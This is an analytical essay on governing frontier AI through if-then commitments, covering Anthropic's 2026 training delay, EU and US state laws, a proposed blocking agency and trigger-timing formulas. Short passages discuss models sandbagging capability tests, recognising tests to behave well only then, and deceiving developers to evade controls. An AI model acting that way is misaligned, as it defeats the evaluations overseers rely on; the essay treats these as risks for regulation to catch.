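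The declaration called for several responses that Anthropic had planned in advance, including ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats from staff or from the models themselves. Anthropic had already finished another response, an automated system for finding ways around its filters. To meet the goal, the system had to do at least as well as all the outside testers in Anthropic's reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the system on 6 October, almost three months before the target date, so it had allowed enough lead time for at least this response.

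None of the planned responses was a delay. The policy also requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, but only if the report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic based its declaration on models it had not yet built, so even that requirement may not apply until a later report.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced a delay anyway on 30 November, twenty days after the declaration (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

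*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei explains the pause. Anthropic had "recently decided" that the next generation of models needed better alignment (models behaving as their developers intend) and security than the company then had. Amodei wrote that the company had acted "proactively" and that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had caused the delay.

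The decision to wait was discretionary. Amodei mentions no pre-written trigger in the paragraph, and the published rules do not fit. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but Amodei says in the same paragraph that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them are careful, and he doesn't claim to have it. The declaration of 10 November may well have influenced the decision, since the delay was meant to improve the same things that the planned responses cover, but the policy did not require a delay after that declaration.

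The delay has the form of an if-then commitment (no training until the safeguards are good enough), but Anthropic did not make that commitment in advance. It chose the standard at about the time it applied it, and will also decide when it has met that standard. In its policy, the company had said only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) then interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did. The written documents were a poor guide to the company's behaviour, which this time was more cautious than expected.

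Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause partly because pausing alone would let competitors get ahead, yet in this episode it judged a short delay acceptable. This suggests that Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as to delay for up to six weeks whenever it crossed a threshold without the recommended safeguards. It does not refute the argument about competitors, which concerned pauses of unknown length.

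#### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

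The two figures measure different things. Starting one training run late can delay a product by six weeks and lose the company sales. But Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, which limits its effect in the group's model. If the estimate is about right, the delay did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. It may still have been worthwhile, because its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training, and the estimate does not address whether six weeks was enough for that.

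Amodei also announced an experiment that is closer to a rule. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These milestones are not quite the same as "dangerous capabilities", so the comparison with two to three days is rough. Still, a short wait that applies to every new model appears to cause several times as much delay as a single longer one.

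The waiting period also avoids most of the trouble with thresholds. Someone only has to recognise a new frontier model and count 14 days, without deciding whether the model could help build a weapon or has doubled the speed of research. But the wait is the same however dangerous the model turns out to be, and Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment.

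## Can a law tighten by itself as AI becomes more capable?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no outsider had the power to enforce it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that cover the most advanced AI models. But a legislature can take years to amend a law, and AI changes faster than that. To keep up without amendment, a law would need to set out its later steps in advance, as the Swiss levy did. Most duties in these laws depend on how much computing power a developer uses or how much money it earns. When a duty depends on what a model can do, the developer usually decides which abilities count.

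### What the duties depend on

The laws measure computing power in operations, the individual calculations that computers perform while training a model.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | What the developer's own framework decides | What depends on measured capability | Who can change the computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Risk tiers and safeguards, for companies that sign the code | Whether the model has "systemic risk" | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
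| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Capability thresholds and safeguards | Only what the developer chooses | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | The legislature |
| Illinois's SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California, with a yearly audit | Same as California | The legislature |

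#### Europe

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by technical tools such as benchmarks. The law uses computing power as a stand-in for capability and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test.

The threshold is a stand-in for capability, and exceptions are possible in both directions. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold may contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose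 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designation.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule that it makes under powers granted by the law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. This is much quicker than amending the AI Act, but the Commission does not have to act when AI reaches any particular level. The Act also has only one tier for systemic risk, so the provider of a model far above the threshold has the same statutory duties as the provider of one just past it.

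The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds further steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Measure 4.1, under which signatories define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, so a signatory always has to describe a level of danger beyond its present model. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory defines the tiers and makes that judgement itself, though the EU's AI Office can question both.

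#### Three American states

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which took effect in January 2026. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards based on their test results. California specifies neither the thresholds nor the safeguards, but it can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

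One duty in the law does depend on how a model behaves. A developer must file a report if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The duty requires only the report, so the model can stay in use.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and nearly the same duties. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

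The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. If a developer reaches one of its own thresholds and does nothing, someone outside the company should notice. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the threshold was sensible. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms are likely to have the required mix of AI expertise, auditing experience and independence.

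#### How fast the states can move

California, New York and Illinois all wrote the 10²⁶ computing threshold into the law itself. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 require yearly reports with any recommended changes. Legislators can ignore this advice. New York's new AI office can also write regulations. The law mentions extra reporting and publication requirements as possible subjects, but not a new computing threshold.

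A legislature can move quickly when the main parties already agree. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced an amendment to the RAISE Act on 6 January 2026 and the governor signed it 80 days later, on 27 March. The governor and lawmakers had negotiated the amendment beforehand, and it mostly loosened the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act had also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, but the amended text has no such clause. This is only one case, but it resembles the drug licences, where an organised group supported loosening.

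### Computing power as a signpost

Laws with a fixed computing threshold tighten in one respect, because they cover more models as developers use more computing power. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

For any given level of ability, however, the same laws loosen over time. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year. It would be equally dangerous but would fall below the threshold in all three states.

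Updating the threshold might not solve this, because the instructions for doing so mostly concern the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time. The Commission wants its threshold to keep singling out "the most advanced models", and California's department must consider whether the definition still covers models at the frontier. If most new models passed 10²⁶, either body could reasonably propose a higher figure. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when competitors release better ones. The Californian legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the law's preamble, which says that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks that may require more legislation.

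Lawmakers still have good reasons to use computing power. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Computing power is also a single number, whereas capability tests, as Anthropic found, can leave even the developer unsure. California's law directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, usable by developers before training and verifiable by outsiders. A capability threshold would do badly on all these criteria, so the yearly advice is more likely to lead to a different computing threshold than to a capability test.

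The federal government's arrangement is more flexible but weaker. A June 2026 executive order set up a review of new frontier models and, according to Crowell & Moring, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. One official can therefore change the threshold without asking Congress. But the review is voluntary, so a lower threshold would not oblige any developer to take part.

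### Is the if-then idea already law?

In February 2026, in an online discussion of Anthropic's new policy, Holden Karnofsky and a critic disagreed about whether if-then commitments had become part of the law. Karnofsky conceded there was much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and that some of the hopes behind the original policies now looked untenable. But he thought SB 53 and the EU code both included significant elements of the idea, since they have developers test for dangerous abilities and match their safeguards to the results.

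The critic saw no progress on if-then commitments at any level of American government, and thought nobody had worked out how to connect capability tests to policymaking. The AI Act was closer to ordinary regulation because it put duties on every frontier developer from the start, rather than only once a dangerous capability appeared. The critic thought safety advocates would have done better to press for direct measures, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres.

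The legal texts support Karnofsky's limited claim. SB 53 requires large developers to address both the "if", a capability threshold, and the "then", a safeguard. It also lets the state fine developers that break the resulting framework. Before the law, a developer that broke such a promise risked mostly embarrassment. The EU code requires more detail, since its tiers must be measurable and must include one that the model has not yet reached.

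The critic is right about the legal consequences of a test in the three states. No test result obliges a developer to stop, or gives an official the power to stop it, unless the developer wrote that into its own framework. A developer could set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years. It can also change them later, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore allow a company to withdraw a promise to pause, much as Anthropic did. In Lohmann's terms, this is an escape clause that requires the company to explain itself.

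The fines may even encourage vaguer promises. A company that commits to pausing at a precise threshold risks a fine if it doesn't pause, while a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break. METR found that nine of the twelve policies published by December 2025 had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. That count would be worth repeating after developers have been subject to the fines for a few years.

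The critic's claim is too strong for Europe, where a finding about a model's capabilities can have legal consequences. Under Article 51, such a finding can bring the model under the systemic-risk rules or release it from them. But the Commission has to make the finding, and the systemic-risk rules have only one level. Any further tightening depends on tiers that the developers define. Karnofsky also noted that the computing thresholds he had seen triggered reporting requirements and did not limit the size of training runs. The state laws fit that description, apart from the duty to have a framework.

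### An agency that could block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic first supported laws that mainly require disclosure because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had seen in its own policy that when a list of requirements is rigid, items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing. A legislature cannot correct such a list in weeks, as a company can.

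By mid-2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for such rules, addressed mainly to the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework has no capability threshold, but Anthropic suggests one may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

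The connection between testing and legal consequences comes through independent evaluation. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A qualified evaluator would examine the developer's most capable models and the unredacted report, then publish its own view. In one version of the proposal, an agency could act if any of these things had happened:

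- The developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. A published finding could therefore lead to a ban, which is the connection the critic found missing.

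The first three conditions are fairly easy to check. The last depends on what counts as "significant", which the framework doesn't define. It also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases, and pay them from a common fund. A developer could also play down the risk in its own report, since that report can be grounds for a ban. The evaluator is supposed to catch this, but Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

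Anthropic says it is undecided about the agency's power to block models. It presents options that lawmakers can combine, including several to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to ask a court for every remedy. It might also be barred from relying on its own view of the risk, so it could act only on the listed violations. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But the agency could not act on a danger its own staff saw if the developer and the evaluator had both missed it.

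Even when a violation is clear, the agency "may" pursue a remedy but does not have to. American drug regulators have the same choice after a failed trial, and in both cases the product stays in use if officials do nothing. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests that the agency could impose a provisional ban. The ban would take effect fast, but inaction would still favour the developer, because the ban would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

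Amodei thinks even stricter rules may be needed, perhaps relatively soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He would not write them yet, for the same reason he opposed detailed rules in 2024. But he worries that governments' current efforts are at least a year behind the technology. If each new step has to wait until the danger is clear, it will probably come late too.

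### Rules that slow research as AI improves

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes ways to control the speed of AI development itself. The group calls its proposals tentative, and they came from less than a week of brainstorming. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The others would let research continue under limits.

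#### Setting shares of computing power

Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as devoting another 5% to them would. The government would measure the abilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, with an index built from many tests, and adjust the required shares accordingly.

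Companies could evade the customer share by buying training data that an outside firm had generated with their models. The group would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. Companies could also label ordinary research as safety work. To discourage this, they would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so that competitors would benefit from any advance in capabilities. But researchers who have to publish may avoid the company's best methods, which would make their research less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

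A company that expected a high score on the index to bring stricter limits might be tempted to train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

The proposal gives no schedule that ties each score to a share. Without one, officials would have to decide each change while companies lobbied against it. A schedule like the Swiss levy's would make the adjustment automatic, but lawmakers would have to choose the numbers before anyone had tried the system.

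#### Making research wait for older models

Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only at least nine months after it finishes training. This wait is almost twenty times as long as the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. A more complicated version would cap the capability index score of models used for AI research.

The nine-month version tightens by itself without any capability test. If models' research ability doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 60% of the newest model's ability. If ability doubles every three months, the old model has only an eighth, so the same rule holds researchers back much more. The group points out that people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should not mind the rule much, because it would have less effect if they are right.

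Auditors would still have to decide when a model is helping with AI research, which may be hard to separate from ordinary programming. The group would like to exempt safety research and testing, but would give up the exemptions if companies exploited them. Lawmakers would also need to define carefully when a model "finished training", because otherwise a company could keep improving an old model and claim that its nine months had already passed.

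#### Capping the risk

If governments could run it well, the group would prefer a system that limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, using safer methods or improving its monitoring, so it could still progress quickly when the assessors thought it safe.

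The 1% figure is an illustration, and the group calls it "enormously high". If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group chose 1% because its example assumes that unrestricted development would carry a 75% risk and that the United States could cut this to about 40% on its own while staying ahead of China. The United States could respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, or relax the limit if China sped up. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on competitors in much the same way.

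Nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past catastrophes, and existing outside assessments, including METR's, do not give numerical estimates of this kind. The group expects companies to press the assessors for low numbers and doubts that any institution could easily resist. It also worries that a hostile government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company, which is harder to do with a rule about computing shares. It warns that a badly run risk cap could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

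#### Choosing when to start

The group is confident that strict limits should begin at about the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. This would be an awkward trigger, because no company has to make that choice and outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer. The group sees a danger in waiting, because the government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one. It therefore recommends trying out moderate limits now, which would also shorten the time needed to introduce strict ones.

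### How firmly each measure binds

| Measure | Who has to act when the condition is met | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and revenue thresholds in the four laws | Nobody; the duties apply at once | Automatic rule |
| Yearly advice to state legislatures | Officials must report, but legislators may ignore them | Advisory plan |
| Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks | The developer | Whatever the developer wrote, with a cheap exit |
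| Blocking power in Anthropic's framework | The agency, if it chooses | Discretion within limits |
| Computing shares adjusted by capability | The government | Automatic only with a fixed schedule |
| Nine-month wait for research models | Nobody | Automatic rule |
| Cap on assessed risk | The assessors, then the government | Forced decision for the assessors |

The automatic rules in the table use quantities that a developer can count, such as operations, dollars or months. When a response depends on what a model can do, a person or company has to interpret the evidence, which gives them discretion. Lawmakers could still decide what happens while that interpretation is under way.

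New York and Illinois already have a suitable legal form, a permission that expires unless renewed. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in either state, and must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, but a legislature could make renewal depend on a recent report from an independent evaluator. A developer that put off its evaluation would then lose its permission without any official revoking it. The penalty would also have to rise. New York charges $1,000 a day for a missing statement, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company that has to file one.

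## What can be written in advance for surprises nobody listed?

State-contingent rules for AI can fail in three ways. A trigger may occur before the safeguard is ready, the people watching for it may be unable to tell whether it has occurred, or something may happen for which the rule has no fitting response. Better forecasts help with the first problem, and better tests help with the second. But nobody can forecast or test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so a regulator can renew a developer's licence based on an evaluation that looked for the wrong dangers. Rule writers therefore also need provisions that work without naming the danger.

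### Dangers that arrive early

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

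Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 still forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had expected in about 2030. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026.

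Forecast errors of this size matter for any safeguard with a due date. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. A company that had scheduled a safeguard to match the forecast would have introduced it eight months late.

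Some forecasts erred in the other direction, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks also overstate AI's abilities. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If Naam is right, a trigger based on benchmarks could be reached long before AI can do comparable work in practice. Rule writers therefore can't solve the problem just by making every date earlier.

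### How much warning a trigger gives

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes nine months to build. The measure doubles 2.25 times during the work, which multiplies it by 4.76. The trigger must therefore be at 1/4.76, or about 21%, of the dangerous level. In general:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the doubling time then falls to two months, the measure rises from the trigger to the dangerous level in 4.5 months. The safeguard is ready 4.5 months too late, when the measure is 4.76 times the dangerous level.

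| Lead time | Trigger if the measure doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 2 months | Delay if planners expect 4 months and get 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 21% | 4% | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 59% | 35% | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 84% | 71% | 2 weeks |

A cautious company could set the trigger for its nine-month safeguard at 4%. But if the measure kept doubling every four months, the safeguard would be ready nine months before anyone needed it.

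Infrequent testing shortens the warning. If a company tests every six months, a model just under the 21% trigger at one test could have a successor at 59% by the next, leaving only three months of warning. To allow for this, the trigger would have to be set at about 7%.

The four-month doubling time is close to the pace measured in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. For a safeguard that takes nine months to put in place, a rule based on the historical figure would have set the trigger at 40% of the dangerous level. At the 2025 pace, that trigger would have given less than six months' warning.

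The current doubling rate of the time horizon is harder to estimate, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's study of Anthropic provides a rough substitute. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a trigger meant to give nine months' warning would now give about 4.5 months, with a range of three to seven.

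The formula also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. If the dangerous level were 30 minutes, a trigger at six minutes would give almost no warning. The formula is more reliable for tasks that take several hours.

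Haasnoot and colleagues recommend pathways planning only where people have time to carry out an action before conditions change too much. In the earlier dike example, the sea rises a fifth of the way to the tipping point while engineers rebuild. In the AI example, capability advances almost four-fifths of the way to the dangerous level in nine months, even if progress does not speed up. A safeguard that takes a month comes much closer to meeting their condition, because capability advances only a sixth of the way in that time.

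### Triggers that nobody can read

Haasnoot and colleagues' other main condition is that monitoring can detect the trend. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss had been falling 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as before.

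A rule requiring action when progress broke its trend would seem to have been triggered, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary research may have reached its models all at once. In that case, the loss would be catching up to its expected level, and the fast pace might not last. An official who had to decide in November whether the trigger had been reached could have defended either answer.

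People can also disagree about whether AI progress changed pace in the past. Epoch AI, a research group, checked four metrics for a speed-up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One metric showed none. It came from a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

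In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore be a late result of the same training methods, rather than a sign that AI is accelerating research. The first explanation would require little more than updating the forecasts, while the second might require a pause. The public data do not show which is right.

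Tests also become less useful as models improve. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, work that begins when models reach METR's 16-hour measurement limit will finish when they reach about 76 hours. If a danger begins with longer tasks than that, METR's present tests cannot show reliably when to start building the safeguard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's staff also have to check whether models earned their scores by exploiting flaws in the tasks, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

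A model that can recognise tests would make the results even harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a badly behaved model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises none, ten tests will miss the problem about 0.1% of the time. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test and behaves well whenever it does, ten tests will miss the problem about 60% of the time. A clean record in testing may therefore be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

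### Events without a fitting response

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI is a complex system, in which small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. Developers can predict how loss will fall as they scale up a model, but not which abilities the model will gain. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few demonstrations, which smaller models of similar design could not do. Researchers have also found that models producing insecure code tend to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

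Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Under this definition, an effect that nobody could reasonably foresee counts only after it has happened.

Broad headings can make it hard to say whether an event was on a list, and can make the list look complete when the responses attached to it are not. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points to a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure during evaluations on 19 July 2026. A rule with a heading for cyberattacks arguably covers such an event. But if the prescribed response is to add safeguards before release, it comes too late for a breach during testing.

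### Forecast errors and worn-out tests as triggers

A company can make its own forecasting errors a trigger. It would publish a forecast range for each of several capabilities and promise a response if too many results fell outside their ranges. The response might be to test twice as often and recalculate all the other triggers with the new doubling time. This is a stricter version of the reassessment in Walker, Rahman and Cave's adaptive policymaking.

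Todd made five formal forecasts and missed two, both because progress was faster than expected. Suppose a rule is triggered by two such misses, and each forecast has a 10% chance of underestimating progress by bad luck alone. If the misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 8% with five forecasts and 61% with twenty, so a company that monitors more measures must require more misses before the rule is triggered.

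The weakness of this design is that forecasters can avoid missing by setting very wide ranges. Outsiders could make the forecasts instead, but superforecasters had the worst record in Todd's comparison. A company could reward forecasters for narrow ranges as well as accurate ones, as forecasting contests often do.

A limit on loss would also work without a list of dangerous abilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This rule prescribes a response rather than only calling for a review.

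Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was only slightly better than GPT-4's, although OpenAI's models had improved greatly in the almost three years between them. A limit on loss could have missed most of that progress.

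Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would double the warning that every other trigger gives. The cap could also cause an expensive false alarm if gw is right that OpenAI's recent improvement is mostly delayed work.

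Companies can also commit to act when a test stops working. METR's notice in May 2026 gave a date on which its time horizons stopped being reliable for the best models. A rule could require a company to pay for a replacement test from that date and, until the replacement is ready, to assume that its models have passed any threshold the old test covered. But tests often become unreliable, and many don't measure anything dangerous, so a company that paused each time would pause constantly. The rule would have to name the few tests that trigger it.

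### Holding back until a model looks safe

Regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that the benefits outweigh the risks, and they do not first have to name every possible side effect. A company can adopt a similar default for AI, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it added safeguards because its biology tests could no longer rule out the danger.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, contains a much stricter version. Once a model exceeds some simple benchmark scores, the developer must run a full evaluation. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must stop frontier development until it can. Before training a more capable model, it must also have an outside organisation approve a written argument that the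 new model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards.

This default produces more false alarms as tests become less informative. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and tests clear half of the harmless models but none of the dangerous ones. The developer would hold back 55 models, 45 of them harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each delay lasts and how much damage one of the ten dangerous models could do.

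The default also protects less well against unlisted dangers than it seems to. A developer has to show that a model is safe from particular dangers, and METR's template refers to a list of hazardous capabilities. A model could pass on every item and still be dangerous in a way nobody had considered. Medicines face the same problem, but trials sometimes reveal unexpected side effects because doctors record whatever happens to a patient. The nearest equivalent for AI is to release a model to a small group first and watch for anything strange, which limits the harm even if nobody knows what to look for.

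### A deadline for deciding

If nobody can write the response in advance, a rule can at least specify who must choose it and how quickly. For example, any evaluator, regulator or senior safety employee could send a notice to a named committee, which would have ten days to publish a decision with reasons. The EU's medicines committee already has a similar deadline and must give its opinion on a conditional licence within 90 days.

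Speed matters because action may become less useful as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. If AI capability doubled every two months, it would grow about 2.8-fold in 90 days but only about 12% in ten days.

False alarms cause little trouble here, because the committee can reject a notice without delaying anything. If it received 50 notices a year and spent the full ten days on each, it would have one or two open at a time. But after repeated false alarms, its members could start rejecting notices out of habit.

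A more serious weakness is that a committee can meet the deadline by deciding to do nothing, or miss it without consequence, as the Colorado River states did in 2022.

### Permissions that expire

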